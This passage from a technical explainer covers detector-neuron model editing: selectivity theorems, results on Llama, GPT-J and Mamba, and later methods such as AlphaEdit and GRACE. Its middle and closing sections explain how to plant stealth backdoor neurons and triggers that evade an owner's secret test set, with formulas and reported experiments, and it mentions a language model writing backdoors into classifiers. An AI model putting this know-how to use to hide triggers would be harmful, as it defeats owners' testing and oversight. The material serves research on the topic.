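Two corrections interfere if their feature vectors are so close that each activates the other's detector. The owner can check for this before using the block by computing the inner product of every pair of detectors, and then remove one of the two corrections or narrow their thresholds. Corrections also need little storage. With feature vectors of 4,096 numbers, each correction takes 8,193 numbers, so 10,000 corrections add about 1% to a model with eight billion parameters.

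### The selectivity theorem

Suppose that prompts come at random from a distribution D, and that n is the intrinsic dimension of their normalised feature vectors at δ = 2θ(θ − 2), which is about −0.02 for θ = 0.005. Sutton and colleagues prove that a random prompt activates a given edit with probability

P ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2).

If a random prompt activates the detector with probability P, two independent random prompts both activate it with probability P². When both do, their feature vectors each lie within 5.7 degrees of y, and so within 11.5 degrees of each other. Two vectors that close together fail the separation test at δ. By the definition of intrinsic dimension, a random pair fails it with probability 2^−(1+n). Therefore P² ≤ 2^−(1+n), and taking the square root gives the theorem.

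| Intrinsic dimension n | Upper bound on P | Expected activations per million prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.00069 | 690 |
| 30 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22 |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | practically none |

The square root halves the exponent, so this bound is much weaker than the 2^−(n+1) for random pairs, but it holds for every prompt the owner might want to correct, whereas the pairwise figure is an average over all of them. In the earlier example, half the data set is one tight cluster and the other half is widely scattered points. With the negative δ used here, every pair inside the cluster fails the test. These pairs are a quarter of all pairs, so n = 1 and the bound is ½. A detector for a point in the cluster does respond to half of all prompts, so no better general bound is possible in this case.

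Real language models are closer to the second row of the table than to the last. Sutton and colleagues report bounds for jet-packs on Wikipedia text that correspond to intrinsic dimensions of about 17 to 21. Their sample of 20,000 prompts contains about 200 million pairs, which is too few to establish a value much above 27.

With θ = 0.05 instead of 0.005, the guaranteed limit on the false activation rate was about 10% or higher in most layers. The theorem covers only prompts drawn from D, so it does not limit false activations for a user who regularly asks questions very similar to the corrected one.

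### Results on three language models

Sutton and colleagues reported their experiments in 2024, on models that are now old and small. Llama 3 8B and GPT-J are transformers, the standard design for language models. Mamba 1.4B is a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text. The prompts came from MCF, a collection of factual statements to complete, and ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. The researchers counted any answer that differed from the collection's as an error, even if it was true.

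In the first experiment, the researchers made 1,000 edits using prompts from each collection, one at a time, at several depths in each model. An edit succeeded if the answer began with the right token and contained the full target text within the first 50 tokens. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt from the same collection activated an edit. A further test used varied texts from the Pile, a large training dataset. None of about 9,700 texts activated any of 1,000 detectors in Llama, and none of about 8,600 did in GPT-J. In Mamba, the average detector responded to 0.016% of the texts.

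The researchers measured side effects using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. They calculated the ratio of the edited model's perplexity to the original model's on the original model's own answers, so a ratio of 1 means no change. At the layers they compared, the average ratio was 1.0007 for Llama and 1.0008 for GPT-J. With ROME, a 2022 editing method in which each edit slightly affects every input, the ratio was 1.036 for Llama and 1.068 for GPT-J.

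Edits worked best about halfway through the model, where intrinsic dimension was highest. In early layers, where it was low, the search for an output vector failed more often, and the edits themselves disturbed other answers. In later layers, most of the small remaining disturbance came from losing the overwritten neuron, since setting that neuron to zero had nearly the same effect. Huang and colleagues had preferred the last layer, partly because their corrections carried over to rewordings better there, but Sutton and colleagues were not aiming for that.

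The researchers also placed 1,000 and then 4,000 MCF corrections in a single jet-pack. False activations, interference between corrections and changes in perplexity all stayed very low, except in Mamba's early layers, where many detectors responded to prompts meant for other detectors. They then tried 10,000 corrections at one layer somewhat past the middle of each model.

| Result with 10,000 corrections | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | Mamba 1.4B |
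|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections that worked | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| False activations, other MCF statements | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| False activations, Wikipedia text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity ratio | 1.0012 | 1.0007 | 1.0000 |
| Theorem's limit for one edit, other MCF statements | 0.18% | 0.27% | 0.48% |
| Theorem's limit for one edit, Wikipedia text | 0.07% | 0.22% | 0.05% |

An owner should expect lower success rates than these, because the researchers included only corrections for which the search had already found a working output vector. They showed that 10,000 corrections can coexist, but not that any 10,000 errors can be corrected. The theorem can't guarantee that a full block is selective, because the limits for 10,000 separate edits add up to more than 1, so the evidence for selectivity comes from the measurements.

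GPT-J's scores on standard benchmarks barely changed after single edits. This is weak evidence that the edits were harmless, because the researchers tested only three edits this way and GPT-J scores too low on some of the benchmarks for damage to show. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, it answered about 12.6% of the questions correctly both before and after editing.

### Selective editing since 2024

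Sutton and several of the same colleagues have since applied detector neurons to image models. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) uses them to protect a developer's model, either by marking it so that its owner can recognise it or by making it useless unless the image contains a secret pattern. In the marking experiments, no other image produced a stronger response than the chosen one. Other images may still have produced weaker responses, so this test is more lenient than requiring the detector not to respond to them at all.

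For language models, the main advance has been in how many edits a model can take. *MEMOIR* (2025) adds a second, initially empty weight matrix beside an existing one. Each edit changes only its own subset of columns, and a prompt activates only the columns relevant to it. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) returns to GRACE's codebook but first scales all keys and feature vectors to length 1. A stored correction then applies if its key's inner product with the new vector exceeds a threshold, which is the same test a detector neuron performs on a sphere.

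After Fang and colleagues made 50,000 successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored above 0.89 out of 1 on the corrected questions, on rewordings of them and on unrelated questions. They also retested GRACE with 1,000 edits. It left unrelated answers intact on all four models in the comparison but almost never matched a reworded question to its correction. The unrelated questions in this benchmark differ clearly in meaning from the corrected ones, which makes their answers easier to leave intact than those to closely related questions would be. *TANSAR* addresses that harder case by replacing the assumption of random keys with measures of how similar the actual keys are.

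Methods that change a model's main weights have also improved. In tests by Fang and colleagues, AlphaEdit, one of the stronger methods, scored 0.82 overall after 2,000 edits but only 0.08 after 10,000. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports stable results for 10,000 edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with a method that limits how far the weights can drift from their original values. The computation needed for each new edit does not grow with the number of earlier ones. Separate detectors are no longer the only way to make thousands of corrections, though they are still easier to remove one at a time than changes to the main weights.

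A correction can have a high success rate and still be shallow. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that language models edited to complete "XX is" with a new answer tended to give the same answer after "XX is not". This suggests that the edits had tied the answer to superficial features of the prompt. A detector neuron is open to a similar objection, because it overrides the response to one feature vector without revising the model's knowledge of the subject.

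## How does the same geometry make hidden triggers cheap?

A corrector can leave correct answers unchanged because high-dimensional feature vectors are easy to separate. For the same reason, a neuron planted by an attacker can stay inactive throughout the owner's tests. The attacker can also choose a trigger that suits the neuron, whereas an owner has to work with whatever inputs the model got wrong.

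### The attack neuron

As defined earlier, a stealth attack must change the output by at most ε on every input in the owner's secret test set V, and by at least Δ on the trigger. Let M be the upper limit on the size of V. Tyukin and colleagues analyse this by splitting the model in two. The first part turns an input into a feature vector x, and the second turns x into an output, such as the score for one class. The attack adds one term to that output:

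A(x) = D · ReLU(κ(⟨x, y⟩ − ½(1 + γ)|y|²))

Here y is the trigger's feature vector, and D and κ are amplification factors. The number γ, slightly below 1, sets the margin, as α did in the separation theorems. The term is a detector neuron whose weights are the trigger's coordinates multiplied by κ.

Suppose ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ γ|y|² for every feature vector x from the test set. The neuron's threshold lies halfway between γ|y|² and |y|², so the quantity inside the ReLU is at most −½κ(1 − γ)|y|² for the test inputs and exactly +½κ(1 − γ)|y|² for the trigger. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so ε = 0. The attacker can choose κ so that the response to the trigger is exactly Δ. A sigmoid, a smooth activation function that never reaches zero, leaves a small ε, which the attacker can make arbitrarily small with stronger amplification.

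If y is an error's feature vector, the same formula gives a corrector. Triggers and correctors both fail when y can't be linearly separated from ordinary operation. *Kolpona* (2026), a method that repairs a language model's mistakes in chip-design code by setting single neurons, skips any kind of mistake that can't be separated this way.

The formula doesn't include the test inputs or their number M, so the attacker can build the neuron without knowing either. The inputs and M affect only the probability that the neuron stays inactive on all of V.

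### The 2020 guarantee

Tyukin and colleagues first calculated this probability in 2020, for an attacker who draws y uniformly at random from the unit ball. The owner's test vectors can lie anywhere in that ball. The excluded-ball argument from the separation theorems, with γ in place of α, then gives

P(success) ≥ 1 − M/(2γ)^n,

which approaches 1 − M · 2^−n as γ approaches 1. For a test set of 10,000 inputs, the guarantee is as follows.

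| Dimension n | Guaranteed success, γ close to 1 | Guaranteed success, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none |
| 20 | 99.05% | 92.2% |
| 30 | 99.999% | 99.98% |

In ten dimensions, the formula gives 1 − 10,000/1,024, or about −8.8. A negative lower bound guarantees nothing, but the attack may still succeed. With γ close to 1, the guarantee first becomes positive in 14 dimensions, where it is 39%, and it passes 99% in 20.

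These numbers are small compared with the hundreds or thousands of coordinates in a typical feature vector. However, the 2020 theorem assumes the attacker can place y anywhere in representation space. In practice, the attacker submits an image or a prompt and the model computes the feature vector, so the attack needs a real input whose feature vector is y or close to it.

### Success at any dimension, and its price

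Tyukin and colleagues (2021) take this problem into account and also let the attacker control how far the trigger lies from the centre. We measure all lengths in units of R, a radius large enough to contain all the test vectors. The attacker picks a random point on a sphere of radius δ ≤ 1 and looks for an input whose feature vector lies close to that point.

Suppose first that the feature vector lands exactly on the chosen point. A test vector x, whose length is at most 1, can then spoil the separation only if the angle between x and y is at most arccos(γδ). Each test vector therefore rules out a cap on the sphere of possible triggers, and

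P(success) ≥ 1 − M · (the cap's share of the sphere).

In any dimension, the cap shrinks to a point as γ and δ both approach 1, so the probability of success can be arbitrarily close to 1 even on a plane. The 2020 guarantee was weak in low dimensions because a random point there often lies deep inside the ball, with possible test vectors all around it. If y is on the ball's surface, a flat boundary that touches the ball there cuts off no other point. A trigger outside the ball always works.

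When the dimension is low, a hidden trigger needs extreme amplification and precision. In two dimensions, for a 99% success rate against 10,000 test inputs, each cap can cover only a millionth of the circle, which requires γδ to be within about 5 × 10⁻¹² of 1. The neuron's response to the trigger contains the factor 1 − γ, so κ has to be about 400 billion times Δ if D = 1. Much milder settings are enough in 200 dimensions. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, κ is 180 times Δ, and the theorem guarantees about 98% success against 2,500 test inputs if the feature vector lands exactly on its target. In 100 dimensions, the theorem gives no guarantee for the same settings.

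A real trigger also misses its target point by some distance. The theorem accounts for this with a relative error, the distance divided by δ. A larger error widens the caps. In the example on the plane, the relative error would have to be below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², but single-precision numbers, a common format for neural networks, carry only about seven significant digits. Success is therefore mathematically possible at any fixed dimension, but an attacker using ordinary precision still needs many dimensions.

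High dimension also helps an attacker who can't see the test set. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that three hidden neurons can hide a trigger from any finite test set using a single coordinate. The test inputs have only finitely many values of that coordinate, so there are gaps between them. The three neurons produce a narrow peak inside one gap and exactly zero everywhere else. But the attacker must know where the gaps are. In a high-dimensional space, an attacker without that knowledge can choose a trigger at random and will probably miss every test input.

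### How the guarantee depends on precision

The 2021 guarantee also holds if the attacker measures distances from the feature vector of an ordinary input instead of from the origin. The trigger can then stay within a chosen distance of that input in representation space, which may help it pass as legitimate data. Tyukin and colleagues calculated their theorems' guarantees for this case with 200 dimensions, 2,500 test inputs, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3.

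| Relative error | Any test set | Random test set | Random test set, trigger varies in five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | none | 0.04% | 32.6% |
| 0.25 | none | 1.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.20 | none | 14.8% | 44.4% |
| 0.15 | none | 53.3% | 50.4% |
| 0.10 | none | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% | 62.4% |
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% | 66.9% |

The guarantee for any test set has to cover the worst case, in which the owner's inputs are as inconvenient for the attacker as possible. This guarantee is useless at an error of 10% but strong at 1%. The last two columns come from another theorem, which assumes that the test inputs are random and not too concentrated. Here, that means no small ball in representation space holds more than 100 times the probability that a uniform distribution would give it.

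With random test inputs, the attack can fail in two ways. The attacker's random step away from the ordinary input may lead towards the centre of the data, where many test vectors lie. This depends on the step, so a larger test set does not make it more likely. Or a single test vector may lie unusually far out in the direction of the step. A larger test set makes this more likely, but the probability for each test vector falls exponentially with the dimension. Tyukin and colleagues call the result "concentrational collapse", because a test set that is large by the worst-case formula can be small in effect.

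Being able to vary the trigger in more directions strengthens an attacker's guarantee when the error is small but weakens it when the error is large. The guarantee depends on the angle between the attacker's step and the direction towards the centre of the data. By the theorem's formulas, this angle must be at least 76° when the error is 0.01 and at least 103° when it is 0.30. In 200 dimensions, random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so nearly every step meets the first minimum and almost none meets the second. With only five directions, the angle varies much more and about a third of all steps exceed 103°, so the guarantee at the larger error is better than with all 200.

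### Attacks on image classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues tested their attacks on two standard collections of small images. One, CIFAR-10, contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The network they attacked classified 87.6% of its test photographs correctly. The attack neuron received a feature vector of 128 numbers, and the owner's secret test set had 1,000 images. The researchers made each trigger from an ordinary photograph, which they darkened to make the attack harder.

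Of 20 attacks that added a neuron, 13 succeeded, and in those the neuron's output was exactly zero on all 1,000 test images. In the other seven, at least one test image activated the neuron. The successful triggers looked very similar to the original photographs, but their feature vectors differed markedly.

On average, only about 9 of the 128 features were nonzero for any one image, so the attacker had far fewer directions to work with than the layer's size suggests. For 1,000 test images and nine dimensions, the 2020 formula gives no guarantee of success, so a success rate of 65% is surprisingly high. But 20 attacks are too few to measure the rate well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%.

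The second collection, MNIST, contains handwritten digits. The researchers attacked 20 separately trained networks, using a secret test set of about 2,475 images. The attack layer received 200 features, of which 109 to 128 were active for the images used. The researchers tried adding a neuron and replacing an existing one. They then confined the trigger's changes to about a third as many directions, and finally doubled the allowed size of the change in representation space.

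| MNIST experiment | Directions available | Size of change, δ | Added neuron | Replaced neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active features | 109–128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Reduced dimension | 32–39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Reduced dimension, larger change | 30–39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The drop in the second row is good evidence that dimension matters. Half of the attacks failed in the reduced space, even though the researchers hit their target points much more precisely there, with relative errors of at most 12% compared with 18% to 44% before. The recovery in the third row also fits the theory. In 35 dimensions and with perfect precision, doubling δ reduces the bound on each test image's chance of spoiling the attack from about 4.5% to 0.006%.

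The theorems predict the direction of these changes better than they predict the success rates. For the first of the 20 attacks in the full space, the worst-case formula bounds the risk from each test image at 15.6%, so it can't guarantee the attacker success once the test set has seven images. Even perfect precision would not have guaranteed success against all 2,475. All 20 attacks still succeeded, so an owner can't assume a model is safe just because a formula gives the attacker no guarantee.

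The MNIST triggers looked noticeably different from the original digits, unlike those for CIFAR-10. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that changes spread over three colour channels may be harder to see than changes in one grey channel. The unmodified networks labelled 14 of the 20 triggers as the digit they resembled, so in those cases the planted neuron caused the wrong answer, rather than an adversarial effect that would have fooled the original network too.

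Replacing a neuron also carries a risk for the attacker, because the network loses whatever that neuron did. The researchers trained 100 MNIST networks for each of five layer sizes and removed the neuron with the weakest outgoing connections from each network. With layers of 400 neurons, more than 90% of the networks still gave the same answer to every test example. With layers of only ten neurons, more than 60% did, but the damage tended to be greater when it occurred. Large layers therefore help an attacker independently of separation, because they are more likely to contain a neuron that can be removed without noticeable effect.

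These experiments used small networks and image collections that researchers now consider easy. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) used the same collections but had a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, do the editing. The model planted backdoors by directly changing a very small share of a classifier's weights, with no measured loss of overall accuracy on clean images.

### Random triggers for language models

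An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts, moving its feature vector gradually towards a chosen point. This does not work for text, because a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens. In Sutton and colleagues' method, the attacker therefore starts from the prompt, drawing a trigger at random from many possible variants of a question. The detector neuron then uses whatever feature vector the model computes for that trigger.

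Their theorem for this case is the counterpart of the selectivity theorem for corrections. There, the edited prompt was fixed and the other prompts were random. Here, the owner's test prompt is fixed and the trigger is random. If n is the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers' feature vectors, at the same safety margin as before, the test prompt activates the attack with probability

P ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2).

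The proof is the same as before, with two random triggers in place of two random prompts.

The bound holds for any test prompt the owner chooses independently of the trigger the attacker drew. It is weaker than the 2020 formula because of the factor ½ in the exponent. By the union bound, a 99% guarantee against 10,000 test prompts requires an intrinsic dimension of about 39, compared with 20 dimensions for random points in a ball. At an intrinsic dimension of 20, this bound gives no guarantee against that many prompts.

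An attacker can influence n by choosing what kind of variants to draw from, and can estimate it by running the model on a sample of them. Sutton and colleagues' experiments kept at most 2,000 possible triggers for each question. These form about two million pairs, too few to establish an intrinsic dimension much above 20. Establishing a value of 39 would take about 1.5 million triggers. The theorem explains why random triggers are hard to hit, but samples of this size are too small to guarantee that a trigger will stay hidden from a large test set.

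Sutton and colleagues tested random triggers on the same three models and two prompt collections that they used for corrections. For the first kind of attack, they added random typing errors to 500 prompts from each collection. For the second, they put an unexpected sentence before the prompt, either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a fixed introductory sentence with typing errors. They made 300 attacks with each type of sentence per collection. They planted every attack separately and repeated the tests at different depths in each model.

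In the attacks with typing errors, other misspelt versions of the same prompt were unlikely to activate the detector. The researchers also checked the reverse case by fixing one misspelt prompt and drawing many possible triggers, which let them compare the results directly with the theorem. The attacks had little effect on the models' answers to other prompts, and most of that effect came from losing the overwritten neuron, as it had for corrections.

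The researchers discarded any candidate trigger whose detector also responded to the plain question. In the tests with unexpected sentences, they also discarded candidates whose detector responded to the added sentence alone. A real attacker could do the same, so this filtering doesn't make the tests unrealistic. But because of it, the measurements don't show how often an owner would expose a purely random trigger by asking the plain question, which is the most obvious test.

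### Can the attacker find a suitable trigger?

The theorems of Tyukin and colleagues assume that the attacker can find an input for nearly any point on the chosen sphere, a condition they call input reachability. For images, this is the most demanding assumption, because many points are out of reach in an ordinary network. For example, a layer that ends in ReLU neurons never outputs a negative number, and in a 128-dimensional space only one in 2¹²⁸ directions from the origin has no negative coordinates.

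The usual remedy is to consider only the directions in which an input can move the feature vector. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the number of those directions then replaces n in the worst-case guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 network, that number was closer to 9 than to 128. The random-test theorem is more favourable because part of its bound still depends on the full dimension, but it requires test data that are spread through that many dimensions.

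The experiments suggest that an attacker need not satisfy the assumption closely. Tyukin and colleagues report no significant difficulty in finding triggers, and all 20 attacks with an added neuron on MNIST worked despite relative errors of up to 44%. However, the researchers treated pixels as real numbers, while ordinary image files store whole numbers. They did not test how rounding would affect the attacks. Rounding limits how precisely an attacker can place a feature vector, so it could matter most in low dimensions, where the guarantee depends on extreme precision.

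One can also choose the neuron first and fit the input to it. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* uses detector neurons to mark a developer's own model. The neuron's weights can be a random vector, and the researchers then optimise an image to activate the neuron strongly. A stronger response separates the image further from natural ones and improves the theorem's guarantee against false alarms. Reachability remains a limit because the result still depends on how strongly a real image can activate the neuron.

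In language models, every prompt an attacker can type has a feature vector, so the attacker can always reach the vector of a trigger that is one complete prompt. It is an open question whether that vector lies far enough from those of the owner's test prompts. A trigger meant to work inside many different prompts requires more, because one separator must cover all the resulting feature vectors. Zeng and colleagues' theorem about their attack on AI agents assumes that linear separators through the origin can do this with a sufficient margin. Their measurements show that the feature vectors contain information about the trigger but, as they acknowledge, do not establish those margins.

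## What happens when an edit must cover many inputs?

A detector neuron for one feature vector corrects one exact prompt. If a correction must also hold for rewordings and consequences, or a trigger must work in many prompts, the edit has to cover a group of feature vectors, and its success depends on what those vectors have in common.

### Why a tight threshold shuts out rewordings

The feature vectors below are invented, and each has length 1 and only three coordinates. The third question resembles the corrected one but needs a different answer, because the British show The X Factor is in English.

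| Prompt | Feature vector | Weighted sum, weights (1, 0, 0) | Weighted sum, weights (3, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What language is X-Faktor in? (corrected prompt) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Which language do X-Faktor's presenters speak? (rewording) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 3 |
| What language is The X Factor in? (near miss) | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| How long does an egg take to boil? (unrelated) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.2 |

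The weights (1, 0, 0) are the corrected prompt's own feature vector, as in a single-prompt edit. With a threshold of 0.995, the neuron responds only to the exact prompt. The threshold must fall below 0.8 to include the rewording, but then the neuron also responds to the near miss and pushes the model towards "Hungarian". With weights (3, 1, −1) and a threshold of 2.8, the neuron responds to both X-Faktor questions but not to the other two. However, the owner needs examples of a rewording and a near miss to find these weights.

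In high dimensions, unrelated prompts are unlikely to trigger an edit, even with a loose threshold. If feature vectors were spread evenly over a sphere in 20 dimensions, at most about 3 in 100,000 would score above 0.8. Real prompts are not spread evenly, so the actual protection can be weaker. Near misses share most of their words with the corrected prompt, so they can lie close to it in any number of dimensions.

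Questions about the consequences of the corrected fact are even harder to cover. The answer to "Could a viewer who speaks only Hungarian follow X-Faktor?" is "yes", but the neuron's outgoing weights push the model towards "Hungarian". A detector that responds to more inputs would only produce the wrong answer more often, because the edit doesn't change the model's knowledge.

A selective edit can fail even if the question stays the same. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions and put a general task instruction in front of each one. The score of GRACE, the codebook method with a radius around each stored key, fell from 0.998 to 0.412. ROME, which has no such radius, fell only from 0.985 to 0.930. Even 0.412 overstates GRACE's performance, because the test supplied the correct earlier tokens while the model answered. When the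 model had to continue from its own tokens, GRACE scored 0.036.

### When can one corrector cover a group of errors?

A calculation shows what a group needs to have in common. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, and each member of the group is the sum of a part c that all members share and an individual part that is at right angles to c and otherwise random. Let a = |c|², which is also the average inner product of two members. The owner has k examples, uses their average m as the neuron's weights, and sets the threshold at a/2.

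A new member of the group scores a on average. An unrelated vector in a random direction scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of

|m|/√d, where |m|² ≈ a + (1 − a)/k.

The corrector works if a/2 is several times this standard deviation. More examples help because their individual parts average out, and more dimensions help because random scores shrink towards zero.

| Shared part a | Dimension d | Examples k | Unrelated vectors wrongly accepted | Group members missed |
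|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 100 | 1 | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.36 | 100 | 10 | 0.3% | practically none |
| 0.36 | 400 | 1 | 0.02% | practically none |
| 0.04 | 100 | 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.04 | 100 | 10 | 29% | 26% |
| 0.04 | 4,000 | 10 | 0.03% | 0.002% |

A single example can correct the whole group if the inputs share a large enough part and there are enough dimensions. With a small shared part in 100 dimensions, ten examples achieve little. More examples can't fully solve the problem, because even if the owner knew c exactly, a threshold that accepted the group would still accept about 2% of unrelated vectors.

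The examples must also represent the group. If all ten come from the same prompt template, their average includes the template's contribution, and the corrector may miss the same error in prompts that use another template. Similar inputs that don't need correcting also trigger the corrector if they contain the shared part, because the calculation covers only vectors in random directions.

Some groups of errors cannot be corrected with a single neuron. A linear separator that responds to every error in a group also responds to every weighted average of their feature vectors. If an input that the model handles correctly has such an average as its feature vector, no choice of weights will make the neuron respond to all the errors but not to that input. The owner then has to divide the errors into smaller groups.

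Gorban and colleagues addressed this case in their 2021 paper on clustered data. They argue that clusters are natural because the world consists of things, and situations differ in which notable things are present. They distinguish three settings in which a system can learn from a few examples. If the data reduce to a few informative features, ordinary statistics is enough. If the data are spread smoothly through many dimensions, the simple separation theorems apply. If the data form dense clusters, a new example is informative because of where it lies relative to them. The cluster structure becomes important as the number of corrections grows, even if it did not matter for the first few. They proposed "multi-correctors" for clustered data and used them on the CIFAR-10 photographs to correct a network's errors and teach it new classes.

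### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Another family of methods uses no threshold. A feed-forward layer first computes a vector k, which contains the output of each of its neurons. It then multiplies k by a weight matrix W to produce the layer's result, Wk. These methods call k the key and Wk the value, so a key here is the outputs of all the layer's neurons for an input rather than one neuron's incoming weights.

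ROME reads the key k₁ at the subject of a sentence, such as "X-Faktor", and finds a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer. In the simplified form given by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, it then adds to W the matrix

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / ⟨k₁, k₁⟩.

For any other key k, the layer's result therefore changes by

Δk = (v₁ − Wk₁) · ⟨k, k₁⟩ / ⟨k₁, k₁⟩.

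Δ is a rank-one matrix, so the change it makes always points in the same direction. The size of the change depends on how similar k is to k₁. A rewording that names the same subject might receive 80% of the change, which may be enough to alter the answer. This is how a ROME edit generalises to rewordings, even though none were used to make it.

The disadvantage is that any key not exactly at right angles to k₁ also receives some of the change. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, a key in a random direction typically receives 1/128 of it, or 0.8%. After 1,000 unrelated edits of equal size, these small changes add up to about 25% of a full edit, and after 10,000 to about 78%. Real keys are less random, so the interference can be worse.

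MEMIT, the successor to ROME, changes several layers and can store thousands of facts at once. It looks for the matrix Δ that minimises the sum of two errors:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The columns of K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts. K₀ and V₀ represent knowledge the model should keep, which researchers usually estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Fitting the new facts more closely can increase the error on the old ones.

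Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove this competition. They calculate a projection P that keeps only the directions the stored keys do not use, so that PK₀ = 0. The edited matrix W + ΔP then gives exactly the old result for every stored key, whatever Δ is. The method chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys K_p of earlier edits.

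For example, suppose the stored keys vary only in their first two coordinates and the new fact has the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). AlphaEdit then makes a change that depends only on the third coordinate. A stored key such as (0.9, 0.4, 0) is unaffected, while a rewording of the new fact with the key (0.5, 0.3, 0.8) receives the full change. But AlphaEdit can't edit a new fact with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), because that key lies entirely in the directions in which the stored keys vary.

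In practice, the protection is approximate. Stored keys rarely leave a direction completely unused, so the researchers treat directions as unused if the keys extend very little along them. The protection also covers only the sampled facts. Each edit takes up some of the unused space, which matters in long sequences of edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. On CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For reworded prompts, it did so in 94% of cases with AlphaEdit, 65% with MEMIT and 61% with ROME. Random choice would score about 50%, because the test compares only two answers. On similar subjects that should have kept their old answers, the model's score fell from 89% before editing to 68% after editing with AlphaEdit. Edits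 can therefore still change answers about similar subjects even when they leave a large sample of stored facts almost untouched.

### How well do edits hold up in realistic use?

Yang and colleagues identified four reasons the usual tests make edits look better than they are. Researchers often test with the same prompt they used for the edit. They feed the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it writes, so one wrong token cannot lead to others. They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors after that point. And they give partial credit for matching tokens.

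Yang and colleagues built a more realistic test from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering datasets. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly before editing. They added an instruction to each question and let the model write its answer and stop by itself. Another language model judged the whole answer. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so the results do not include damage from earlier edits. For Llama 3 8B, four of the methods scored as follows.

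| Method | Exact prompt, usual test | Exact prompt, realistic test | Rewording, usual test | Rewording, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100% | 56% | 99% | 58% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 87% | 57% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% | 89% | 57% |
| GRACE | 100% | 2% | 37% | 10% |

On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% reported in earlier work. Results varied widely by method: fine-tuning reached 61% and GRACE 1%. The broader edits lost much of their apparent success but still worked in more than half of the cases, and rewording lowered their success rate only a little further, if at all.

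Scores depended especially on how the output ended. In a test without the added instruction, ROME's score fell from 95% to 48% when the model could write past the length of the correct answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly, or continued with something irrelevant or false. The high success rates of detector neurons are limited evidence for the same reason, because the test that Sutton and colleagues used ignored anything false that followed the target text.

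Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in succession. In the realistic test, ROME and MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly, and fine-tuning averaged about 40%. GRACE left unrelated answers intact but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. MEMIT's own best score came from storing all the facts in a single batch, but it was still below 30%.

Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit, which was not in that comparison, over longer sequences of edits. They confirmed the original results for 2,000 and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the share of reworded CounterFact prompts for which the edited models preferred the new answer.

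| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 96% | 49% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 48% | 47% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models performed about as well as random choice. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have left no unused directions. However, that would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits, and they leave open whether an evaluation error contributed. Other tests point to real damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end of the sequence. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

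AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, but on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 the edited models did no better than random choice. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the model adds the change without rescaling it. The edited models also tended to write incoherent text, though Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

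These results do not rule out making many corrections that generalise. HoReN, the codebook method described earlier, still scored well on rewordings after 50,000 edits. But a high score for preferring one answer to another, or for matching the correct tokens, does not show that a user would get a correct reply.

### One trigger for many prompts

An attacker who wants a trigger to work in many prompts also needs one edit to cover them all, but can choose a trigger that leaves a strong common direction in their feature vectors, which means a large a in the calculation above. If the trigger is rare in ordinary text, little of that text will closely resemble it. The attacker also chooses the trigger's exact wording, so the edit does not need to recognise rewordings.

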